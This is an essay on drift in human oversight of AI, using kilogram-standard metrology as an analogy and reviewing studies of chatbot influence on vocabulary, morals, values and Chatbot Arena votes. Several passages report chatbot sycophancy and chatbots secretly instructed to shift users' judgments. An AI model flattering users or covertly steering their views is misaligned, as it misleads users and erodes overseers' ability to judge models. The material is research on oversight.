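In at least one case, the normal procedure removed a disagreement that could have been a warning. *A summary of the Planck constant measurements using a watt balance* (2015) reports that a routine calibration in 2010 found a 45 µg difference between the US mass scale and the BIPM's. The United States shifted its scale to match the BIPM's, which was itself wrong by then. Lars Nielsen, a Danish metrologist, was the first to identify a possible problem with the BIPM's scale, but at a 2015 meeting a colleague said it was a shame that Nielsen's work was only then being published.

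### What the prototype revealed

In 2014 the BIPM took the prototype and its six official copies out of the safe, cleaned them, and weighed them against the working standards. Every working standard had lost between 18 and 88 µg since 1992. Because the BIPM had recorded only part of this loss, anything it weighed against the working standards came out about 35 µg too heavy, an error five times the stated uncertainty.

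In *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (2015), Michael Stock told the committee that the BIPM had noticed the relative drift within the set "but not the common drift", because the prototype was not available.

The working standards had probably lost mass, rather than the cylinders in the safe gaining it. The copies in the safe had changed against the prototype by only 1 µg on average. So had a cylinder belonging to the French Academy of Sciences, which had been kept unused in a different building in Paris since the last round. If the working standards had stayed the same, all eight cylinders would have had to gain almost the same amount in two different places. That also wouldn't explain why the working standards' losses varied so much, or why those that staff had weighed most often had lost the most.

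### Why use would cause a loss

The likely cause is wear, with each weighing removing a tiny amount of metal. Estefanía de Mirandés of the BIPM fitted models to 546 comparisons from 1992 to 2013. In her preferred model, a cylinder's mass loss depended on how often staff had weighed it and on which balance. The fit was best if cylinders began to wear on one balance in 2004, and staff had modified that balance in July 2004. The drift nearly stopped in 2010, when the balance went out of service.

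The minutes also record doubts. De Mirandés had chosen among four similar models, and Carl Williams of the US standards institute noted that earlier models had turned out to be physically incorrect. But later data supported the wear explanation. *Analysis of BIPM mass data focusing on the period 2010-2016* (de Mirandés, 2016) compared cylinder no. 42', which staff had weighed 1,762 times since 1992, with no. 9, weighed 305 times. Between February 2014 and November 2016, no. 42' lost between 7 and 14 µg, depending on the model, while no. 9 changed by at most 1.4 µg.

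### Tiers of use

The BIPM's remedy was to make sure that some standards get far less use than others. Since 2015 it has kept its cylinders in tiers, which Stock (2021), in *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*, sets out:

| Tier | Number of cylinders | How often the BIPM uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype and official copies | 7 | Very rarely |
| Exceptional use | 3 | Once every five years, after cleaning |
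| Limited use | 3 | Once a year |
| Current use | 6 | 4 to 10 times a year |

Each tier checks the one below it. If weighing wears the cylinders down, those in current use will lose mass fastest, and the yearly comparison with the limited-use tier will show a gap. The limited-use cylinders wear too, but more slowly, and the five-yearly comparison is meant to detect that wear. The BIPM also cut the total number of weighings.

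Comparing tiers can't reveal a drift unrelated to use. Metal surfaces collect contamination from the air even in a safe. When the BIPM cleaned the prototype and its six copies in 2014, each lost between 13 and 17 µg of contamination, most of it built up over 22 years. Weighing the seven against one another before cleaning would have shown differences of only a few micrograms, since they had all become dirty at about the same rate.

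The new system also had a shared drift. The exceptional-use cylinders lost about 9 µg when the BIPM cleaned them in 2019. Staff assumed that the cylinders in current use had become dirty at a similar rate, and in 2021 the BIPM sent its customers corrections of 1.8 µg for each year since 2014. The cleaning exposed this drift, rather than the difference in use between the two sets of cylinders.

### What the prototype could not reveal about itself

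The 2014 comparison worked because the prototype defined the kilogram, so its mass in kilograms could not change. If it lost metal, everything else became heavier in kilograms.

A round of weighings that ended in 1992 troubled metrologists. Most of the copies had gained mass relative to the prototype, by roughly 50 µg over a century, but the copies might have gained mass, the prototype might have lost it, or all of them might have changed by different amounts. In *Monitoring the stability of the international prototype of the kilogram* (1995), the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM) cited the "fundamental impossibility" of using these results to settle whether the prototype and its copies had kept the same mass.

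*The Improvement of Joule Balance NIM-1* (2014) points out that the official copies are made of the same material as the prototype and kept in the same protective conditions, so it is unreasonable to assume that the prototype alone never changed. More copies would not have helped, because without an absolutely stable reference nobody could know how fast the prototype was drifting.

The 2014 weighings did not confirm the earlier trend. At 50 µg a century, the copies would have gained about another 10 µg relative to the prototype since 1991, but on average they lost 1 µg. This is reassuring about the set's consistency, but it doesn't show that the prototype was stable, because all seven cylinders could have gained or lost mass together.

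### From a cylinder to a constant

The 1995 resolution urged national laboratories to develop independent ways of monitoring the prototype and, eventually, to base the kilogram on a constant of nature. In 2019 metrologists redefined the kilogram this way by fixing the Planck constant, which relates a photon's energy to its frequency, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

One way to get from this number to a mass is the Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force. It works in two steps. First, a current I runs through a coil in a magnetic field and holds up the object. If the object has mass m, g is the strength of gravity, B is the strength of the field and L is the length of wire in the coil, then

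mg = BLI

B and L are hard to measure accurately. In the second step, the experimenters therefore move the same coil through the same field at a speed v and measure the voltage U that this produces:

U = BLv

Combining the two equations removes both B and L:

m = UI / (gv)

Quantum devices measure the electrical quantities in terms of the Planck constant, so the result doesn't depend on any standard cylinder.

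The other method uses a nearly perfect sphere of silicon. Experimenters measure its volume and the spacing of its atoms, work out how many atoms it contains, and multiply by the mass of one atom, which they derive from the Planck constant. They then correct for the surface layers. The two methods rely on very different measurements, so they are unlikely to share an error, and neither is affected by the wear that changed the working standards.

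Metrologists did not want the size of the kilogram to jump in 2019, so they chose the Planck constant's value by measuring it in the old kilogram. They needed the prototype in 2014 for this measurement. Since the change, the prototype has been an ordinary object whose mass they can measure.

### Why laboratories still use a consensus value

The new experiments do not agree well enough for each country to rely on its own. Stock, Davidson and Fang (2022) report in *Dissemination of the kilogram following its redefinition* that in 2017 the differences between the experiments would have been as large as 70 µg, twice the error that the BIPM had found in its working unit. The CCM therefore asked laboratories to use a consensus value, an average across the experiments, until the experiments agree better.

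The current consensus value took effect on 1 March 2026. Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, average the three most recent international comparisons. In these, the mass of a 1 kg standard was 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 µg below the value based on the BIPM's working standards, and the average is 14.9 µg below. The previous consensus value was 7 µg below, and a rule limits each change to 5 µg, so the new one is 12 µg below, which makes the prototype's mass 1 kg minus 12 µg.

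The uncertainty is 20 µg, so the result is consistent with the prototype still having a mass of exactly 1 kg. The CCM chose this figure to reflect what a mature experiment can typically achieve, rather than calculating it from the data. In the 2024 comparison, the results of the ten participating institutes ranged from 51 µg below the BIPM's unit (Switzerland, with an uncertainty of 54 µg) to 9.5 µg above it (Canada).

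Metrologists still need the metal cylinders, because the comparisons are years apart and the BIPM's working standards link one to the next. Stock and Davidson put the uncertainty in the stability of the BIPM's unit from 2019 to 2025 at 5 µg, which is smaller than that of any individual experiment. The cylinders are better at detecting small changes over a few years, but they could all be drifting together, which the noisier experiments can detect if the drift grows large enough.

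Laboratories will be able to use their own experiments once enough of those experiments agree. Stock, Davidson and Fang's criteria include at least five consistent experiments, which must cover two independent methods.

### What carries over to overseers

An AI laboratory could copy the tiers used for the kilogram. One group would judge AI output every day, a second would judge a set of test cases once a year, and a third would do so every five years. If the daily work itself shifts people's standards, the laboratory will see a gap open between the groups. If standards shift because everyone lives in a culture that AI has influenced, the people who rarely judge will shift too, just as the unused cylinders became dirty in the safe. Since people can't be isolated from that culture, the closest equivalent to a stored cylinder is probably a sealed record of old judgments.

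The case also suggests that when a group of raters disagrees with the majority, a laboratory should record the disagreement before retraining them, because, as with the US mass scale, it may be the majority that has drifted.

A sealed reference also needs a check, which more references of the same kind can't provide, so metrologists had to find methods that didn't rely on metal cylinders. For overseers, the equivalent would be a way to test a judgment without relying on the opinions of people from the same culture.

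It is much less clear that such a test exists for values. When the BIPM found the 35 µg gap, it knew which side to correct because the prototype was right by definition. If overseers now give a 6 to advice that once got a 4, no definition makes the earlier score right. Metrologists can also expect their experiments to converge as the equipment improves, since they are all measuring the same constant. Nobody has identified such a constant for good advice, and philosophers disagree about whether the question of what makes advice good has a single right answer.

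## Is AI moving whole populations in the same direction?

The evidence so far is mixed. Since late 2022, people have started using some of the words chatbots favor, even in unscripted conversation. Short conversations with AI can also shift people's moral ratings and the values they bring to a decision. But nobody has yet shown that ordinary use of AI causes a lasting shift in most people's judgment in the same direction.

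To count as the shared drift that would defeat a comparison between groups, a change has to pass four tests:

- It goes one way. If AI makes half of a population stricter and the other half equally more lenient, the average stays where it was.
- It lasts. A shift that fades within the hour can't add up over years.
- It reaches people who don't use AI. Otherwise a panel of non-users would reveal the drift.
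- It affects judgment as well as words. An overseer can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary and still approve exactly the same outputs as before.

### Chatbot words in everyday speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase", far more often than people did. These words soon spread through scientific writing, but that is weak evidence that people's own vocabulary changed, because the writers may have pasted in ChatGPT's text. People can't paste text into spontaneous conversation, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). The expanded study now covers 737,083 hours of unscripted talk from episodes published up to April 2026.

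"Delve" might have become more common without ChatGPT, so the researchers needed to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They measured the share of episodes containing the word each month. Then, from words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids, they found the weighted mix whose share had most closely tracked that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. This mix, called a synthetic control, estimates how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. Any gap between the two after the release is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

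In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). As a check, Yakura and colleagues ran the same procedure on the comparison words, and only about 1% of them differed as much from their own controls. The use of "delve" rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts but by only 9% in a sample from all categories, and it fell by 7% in sports podcasts. The effect was therefore strongest where people probably used ChatGPT most, and weak among podcasters in general.

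The use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. By the last six months of the data, it was 15% below the control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the all-category sample. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained elevated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common after its release, 13 of them clearly so, and two clearly became rarer.

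Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a weaker version of the pattern in 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. Of 20 words that chatbots overuse, 14 became more common after 2022 (five significantly) and six became rarer (two significantly). Synonyms of these words showed no overall trend. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause.

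The synthetic control can be contaminated in the same way as a reference panel, since ChatGPT may have changed the comparison words too. Yakura and colleagues left out close synonyms for this reason, but they acknowledge that ChatGPT may still have influenced the other words.

They also tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. In the experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with an AI partner that consistently used one of two synonyms, for example "mug" rather than "cup". Participants spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles, then described nine new pictures aloud for a future human partner. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

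The effect was about as large as earlier studies had found in conversations between people. Friends copy each other's words in many directions at once, but hundreds of millions of people talk to a few chatbots, so the same words reach all of them.

### Moral judgments and values

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people, with an average age of 23, to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below.

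Arguing for leniency lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 7.1, and two weeks later it was 7.0. Arguing for strictness raised it from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other four cases stayed at about 5.4 throughout. There was a small and inconsistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

The study is small, and only 26 people contributed to the result on strictness. Some of the movement could also be regression to the mean, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The control cases would not reveal this because their average was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that separate checks ruled out regression to the mean.

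The researchers also conclude that participants were unaware of the persuasion, because participants liked the two chatbots equally and found them equally convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is steering them and still like that person. The larger limitation for the question of shared drift is that the researchers chose the direction of the persuasion. The experiment shows that a chatbot can move moral judgments when told to, but not that ordinary chatbots do.

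*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested models without instructing them to persuade. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Each participant wrote about three different dilemmas, and after each one rated how well descriptions of various values fitted them. Before writing about the second, 150 of them talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to act as a thinking partner and never to recommend an answer. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

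All three models moved people towards personal values, mainly ambition and achievement, and away from social ones such as tradition and care for others. Compared with the group that only read, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51, roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation). The directions were similar enough to be consistent with all three models moving people the same way. If so, a laboratory couldn't protect its overseers from this shift by giving them a competitor's assistant. How much people liked or trusted their chatbot did not predict how far they moved.

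By the third round, which involved no AI, the difference from the reading group had almost disappeared. But both groups had seen AI-written text, so comparing them could not show whether reading it causes a shift by itself. The reading group's scores moved gradually towards personal values over the three rounds, which could be an effect of the AI text or of answering similar questions three times.

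AI can also influence people's views while they write. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with an assistant that favored one side of a debate, and their own views afterwards leaned the same way. Some of the same researchers have since run two larger experiments, with 2,582 people. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reports that biased autocomplete suggestions moved writers' attitudes towards the assistant's position. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and also occurred among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

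The researchers built that bias in, and an ordinary chatbot seems to have a much smaller effect. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment with the summaries that popular chatbots give when asked about historical events. On a scale where higher numbers are more liberal, people's opinions averaged 3.47 after they read Wikipedia's text on the events and 3.57 after they read a chatbot's default summary, according to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*.

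### Do people move the same way?

In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), the largest of the experiments on undirected conversation, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six chatbots. About 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue at length with one another and with experts. So AI may be pushing people towards more considered views, which would be a welcome change.

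The participants' opinions did not converge. The spread on each proposal widened slightly, though not significantly more than in a control group that had talked about travel. People's rankings of their values did not converge in Rahman's study either. But a group can drift together without converging. If a strict overseer and a lenient one both move up by a point, they disagree as much as before, even though the standard has moved. A laboratory that checked only whether overseers were becoming more alike would miss this shift.

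Other evidence suggests that AI pushes people's political views apart. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.9 million posts and comments on Reddit's largest political forum. It compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. Neutral users moved left, but only about a tenth as much.

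The likely reason is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is talking to them. Wang and colleagues found that comments written with ChatGPT were more likely than human ones to echo the post they replied to. *AI Pandering* tested chatbots on simulated users with various political personas, and the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. The evidence on politics therefore counts against a simple one-way movement.

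The Reddit comments became markedly less toxic and hostile after the release, even as their politics diverged. Some of them came from ChatGPT, so the change doesn't show that the people posting had become more civil. Still, a population's tone can shift in one direction while its political views diverge.

Sycophantic personal advice could push users in the same direction even when their plans are opposite. Suppose a chatbot assures one user that ending a friendship is reasonable and another that clinging to one is reasonable. Both learn to expect approval, and over time both might become more lenient about what counts as acceptable, which is the kind of standard that overseers apply. This is a conjecture that political data could neither confirm nor refute.

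In the Financial Times, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch reached a different conclusion about politics. According to beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, he found that all the popular chatbots nudge conversations from extreme positions towards moderate, expert-aligned ones, with Grok steering towards the center-right. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable". It also measured what chatbots do in conversations, not what people believe afterwards. If the finding is right, people at both extremes would move towards the middle, and the average might hardly change.

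### Reaching people who don't use AI

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults say they use AI daily. Researchers could therefore still find people who rarely use it, at least in the United States, but AI may influence those people anyway.

People who use a search engine may read an AI summary without choosing to. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed people search results on four public issues, some with an AI-written summary that took a side. Readers' attitudes moved towards the summary's position, and their attitudes on the issue moved further when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. Someone who refuses to use chatbots could still be influenced this way every day.

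AI also reaches people through human writing. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) finds that AI help in writing an opinion changes how readers perceive both the writer and the opinion. On Reddit, everyone who read the forum saw the ChatGPT-written replies, whether or not they used ChatGPT.

People also pass on what they pick up. Yakura and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated network of speakers who copy one another's words. When a highly connected source always uses one variant, it spreads even to speakers who have no contact with that source, and much further than when an ordinary speaker does the same. The simulation shows how AI could influence people who don't use it, but doesn't measure how much this happens.

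The podcast data can't show whether AI has changed how non-users speak, because nobody knows which speakers used ChatGPT. "Delve" may have spread from users to non-users, or users may account for the entire rise. There is even less evidence on moral judgment. Researchers would need to have people who avoid AI judge the same cases year after year, and nobody seems to have published such a study. The search experiment shows that a summary can change a reader's attitude within minutes, but it doesn't show that the standards of non-users have moved.

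### Do the changes last?

The evidence on judgment clearly fails the test of persistence. In Rahman's experiment, the AI was not instructed to persuade, and people's judgments moved in the same direction, but the effect had disappeared by the next task, in a session that typically took half an hour. In Teng's experiment, the effect lasted two weeks, but the chatbots were instructed to produce it and pushed people in both directions. No study has found a lasting change in judgment that goes in one direction and comes from ordinary use.

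*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is the most relevant experiment on longer use, with 3,160 participants. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

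Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because they assign people to openly persuasive conversations, which chatbots can't force anyone to have. The result is also evidence against rapid drift, because if a chatbot meant to change a particular view barely changes it in two months, one that isn't meant to will presumably change that view even less.

The experiment is less informative about slow drift. In the earlier model of overseers, individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so an effect of 0.034 standard deviations is about 0.05 points. If people moved that far every eight weeks without moving back, they would drift about 0.33 points a year, more than the 0.2 points a year in the model. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the effect would build up like this. If the three groups were of equal size, chance alone would typically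 produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations, before any adjustment for people's earlier answers, so the true effect might be zero. But an experiment of this size can't rule out a drift that would matter to a laboratory over ten years.

Other long studies have mostly measured how people feel about AI. In *Tailored to you*, participants rated a chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it with each session. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 Americans to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed unwise things they were considering, and the researchers tracked whether they came to prefer AI to people for personal advice. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing feelings with an AI just once made people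 more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. The researchers then worked with OpenAI on a follow-up in which people talked to AI every day for a month.

Someone who comes to prefer AI's advice will ask for more of it, so these studies are relevant to how exposure grows. But a person could change whom they ask without changing their standards. Population surveys also leave open whether standards have changed. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers how often Americans think they interact with AI and how they view its impact, but not whether AI has changed their other opinions.

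To test persistence properly, researchers could give some people an ordinary AI assistant for a year or more, give others none, and ask both groups to judge the same cases at intervals. Indirect exposure to AI would also affect the group without an assistant, so the experiment will get harder to run the longer researchers wait.

### How training could return the change to people

Even a temporary influence could matter if something renews it, and the way companies train AI might do that. If one model has influenced the people whose ratings train the next, the new model learns a standard that the previous one helped to set, and may pass it on to everyone who uses it.

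An example with invented figures shows what the loop adds. Suppose that people slightly favor comforting answers, so each new model ends up 0.5 points more lenient than the people who rated it. Before the next model arrives, people move 40% of the way towards the current one, or 0.2 points. The next model learns from their new ratings and is again 0.5 points more lenient than they are. The gap never closes, so people move another 0.2 points with every new model. If the developer had kept the first model, people would have moved towards its standard by no more than 0.5 points in total.

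The push towards leniency in this example comes from people's preference for comforting answers, not from the loop. The loop removes the point at which that push would stop. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research that found such a preference, with people placing more trust in models that validate them than in less sycophantic ones. They worry about a related loop, in which using AI weakens people's ability to oversee it and training then reinforces their poorer oversight.

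Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish this from the better-known problem of model collapse, in which models deteriorate because they train on text that other models wrote. Developers can reduce model collapse by filtering out AI-written text or paying people to write new material. These measures don't help if AI has already changed the people, because the new human data carries AI's influence too. Yakura and colleagues similarly argue that speech can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training.

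Researchers have tested parts of the loop. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When the algorithm disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time, and their judgments became more biased after they worked with it. Human ratings may also affect which words chatbots use. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier work that traces the overuse of some words to training on human feedback. If so, raters' preferences may have helped make ChatGPT overuse "delve", which podcasters then picked up.

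*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies the loop as a whole. Lock-in means that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge. In the paper's mathematical model, one AI and many people all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and also consults the AI. The AI's only evidence of its own comes from similar noisy measurements, and it forms its estimate largely by pooling everyone's beliefs. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

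Whether this gets out of hand depends on how much of a belief comes back after a round trip. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. With N − 1 people, a round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If the group size multiplied by the two trust weights is less than 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If the product is more than 1, the echoes grow faster than new evidence arrives, and early errors make the whole group confident of a false answer. A group of 100 people recovers when both weights are 0.08 (100 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64) but locks in when both are 0.12 (1.44). These are low levels of trust, although Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each individual's view less weight as groups get larger.

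The result depends on the model's assumptions. The model leaves out that real people talk to one another, check facts, and can learn that a chatbot tends to repeat what they say. It also assumes that there is a true answer, which may not be the case for a question such as whether to tell one's wife about losing a job.

Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority read everyone's opinion and announced a summary, and the simulated people updated their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, opinions converged near one extreme. Because a single model played every part and was told to defer, the simulation shows how lock-in could happen rather than how people behave.

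For evidence from real use, they turned to WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on those to do with morality, politics and religion. The results were mixed:

- For users of GPT-4, variety on these topics fell over the year, but for users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 it rose.
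- The trend turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, which is what the loop would predict if each version had learned from more recent human data.
- In an analysis of the most active users that allowed for who they were, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

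Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They don't know why variety fell at the version changes, and something else around the same dates could be responsible. The models may not have trained on the WildChat conversations, so the argument assumes that those conversations resemble ChatGPT use in general. Less variety also doesn't necessarily mean shared drift, since people can raise a narrower range of topics without changing their minds about any of them, and opinions can become less varied while the average stays the same.

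We still need separate evidence on whether the raters' standards have already moved together. If they haven't, training would pass on the older standard and could even pull the public back towards it.

### Do people notice and correct the change?

The decline in the use of "delve" supports a more hopeful view, in which people notice AI's influence and resist it. After newspapers and social media made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, speakers seem to have begun avoiding it. OpenAI also changed its models, and later versions used "delve" less than people do. The public and the company corrected the change within about two years, although Yakura and colleagues can't separate their effects.

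The rise of "delve" was unusually easy to notice because anyone can count a single conspicuous word, and years of old recordings and texts showed how rare it used to be. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention, and their use stayed elevated. In the experiment with synonyms, 97% of participants did not notice the chatbot's pattern, and people can't correct for a pattern they haven't noticed. A shift toward a slightly more lenient view of comforting lies would be even harder to notice, because no word would mark it as coming from AI.

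The correction also went too far, and people ended up using "delve" less than they probably would have if ChatGPT had never existed. Avoiding a word because chatbots use it is also a change that chatbots caused, and it went in the same direction across several kinds of podcast.

Evidence on whether warnings help is divided. Rahman and colleagues note that warning people about the biased writing assistant did not protect them. But in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning did help people who were about to talk to a chatbot that would try to change their views. The difference may be that someone in a conversation can see the chatbot's argument and dispute it, whereas someone writing an essay is thinking about the essay. Most overseers are probably closer to the essay writer, since they meet AI's standards while busy with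 something else.

The hopeful reading is risky for a laboratory because the visible signs of AI's influence may disappear first. Someone who tracked AI's effect on the culture by the use of "delve" would have concluded by 2025 that the effect was over.

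## Have people who rate AI systems already drifted together?

At least one large group of them has. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters became steadily harsher towards models that had not changed. The drift affected their judgments rather than their vocabulary. But they became stricter, not more lenient, and their votes reflect how good they thought the answers were, not how ethical.

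### How the votes work

A visitor to the site types a prompt, and two models answer it side by side. The visitor then votes that one answer is better, that the two tie, or that both are bad. The site picks the models and hides their names until after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the result.

Companies often update a model without changing its name, so Chen and colleagues kept only models with fixed versions. Some were dated versions that a company had promised not to alter, such as gpt-4-0314. Others were open-weight models, whose developers had published a single finished copy. This left 106 models, which were compared in 2,231 different pairs.

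Chen and colleagues then compared the votes on each pair of models only with earlier votes on the same pair. If people vote on the same two models in 2023 and again in 2024, a change in the votes has to come from the voters, the prompts, or how the website runs.

They describe a vote with a simple rule. A voter sees answers of quality q₁ and q₂ and has a minimum standard, r. The voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls short:

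max(q₁, q₂) < r

Voters will reject the same pair more often if r rises, or if they look more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers q₁ and q₂. Chen and colleagues count both as voters becoming pickier, because the two can't be told apart from the votes.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), which is fast given an average share of 17.1%. In 2024 alone, the share rose by 1.91 points a month.

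The raw numbers show the same thing. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen pairs, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Few pairs were on the site for the full 15 months. Of all the votes, 92% were cast in 2024, and a typical vote concerned a pair that was on the site for about two months. The 15-month trend therefore combines many short, overlapping comparisons. Among the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

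None of this shows in the site's overall figures. Among all votes, including those on new models, the share for "both are bad" was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. But the models had improved so much over that period that a typical one from the end would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the start. Someone who tracked only the overall share would have concluded that AI had made no progress.

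### Did something other than the voters change?

People may have started asking harder questions. The public data don't include the text of the prompts, but they list each prompt's language and length, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven difficulty labels. One AI model assigned those labels to all the prompts using the same written criteria. Adjusting for these features lowered the trend only slightly, to about 1.6 points a month. On easy, single-question English prompts, the trend was 1.30 points a month.

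Chen and colleagues also calculate that unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain away the trend. But this calculation assumes that prompts explain very little of how people vote. If prompts could explain 10% of the variation in votes, the figure would fall from 36 to 2.7. The best test would use identical prompts, but the nearest thing in the data, a set of frequently repeated prompts, was too small to settle the matter.

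*A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a 2025 post from LMArena's operators, reports a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding on the site. The share of prompts that test whether a model follows instructions also appeared to drop, but mostly because the operators had switched to a stricter AI model for sorting prompts.

The companies or the website may also have changed how they ran the models, for example by adding hidden instructions or limiting the length of answers. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in the length of each model's answers, which stayed steady throughout for only eight of the 40 models they checked. For pairs of those eight, the rise was 1.16 points a month, so such changes may account for part of the trend, but probably not all of it.

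The third possibility is the website's design. The code for its voting page changed 56 times during the period. Chen and colleagues measured a trend of 1.03 points a month within the stretches between changes, and 2.61 points a month when they counted only the eleven largest changes. The jumps at those eleven changes were about the same size as jumps on dates when nothing had happened.

The share jumped at other times, by about 5 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024 and by about 9 points in the last week of the data, when the number of daily votes suddenly grew. A slowly rising standard wouldn't produce such large jumps. They may have happened because a famous launch attracts different people, who ask different questions. Leaving out the last week reduces the trend to 1.56 points a month.

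The trend was upward in all 28 versions of the analysis and statistically significant in 27. Its direction is therefore well supported, but its size is less certain, since the estimates range from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month.

### Returning voters and newcomers

A pool of raters could become harsher even if no individual changes, for example if the early visitors were enthusiasts and the later ones sceptics. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month and compared each person's votes with their own earlier ones. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared votes by the same person on the same pair, it rose by 2.30 points a month, although this result is based on only 11,642 votes.

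Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. Chen and colleagues looked only at each voter's first recorded vote and found that "both are bad" became 1.25 points more likely with each later month of arrival. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair than a newcomer in May 2023.

The site identifies voters by their network address, which makes both results less secure. Several people can share an address and one person can use several, so some apparent newcomers had probably voted before from a different one. The real newcomers may also have differed from the people who joined earlier. The reason matters little to an institution that wants to use newcomers as a fresh point of comparison, because these newcomers did not judge by the 2023 standard.

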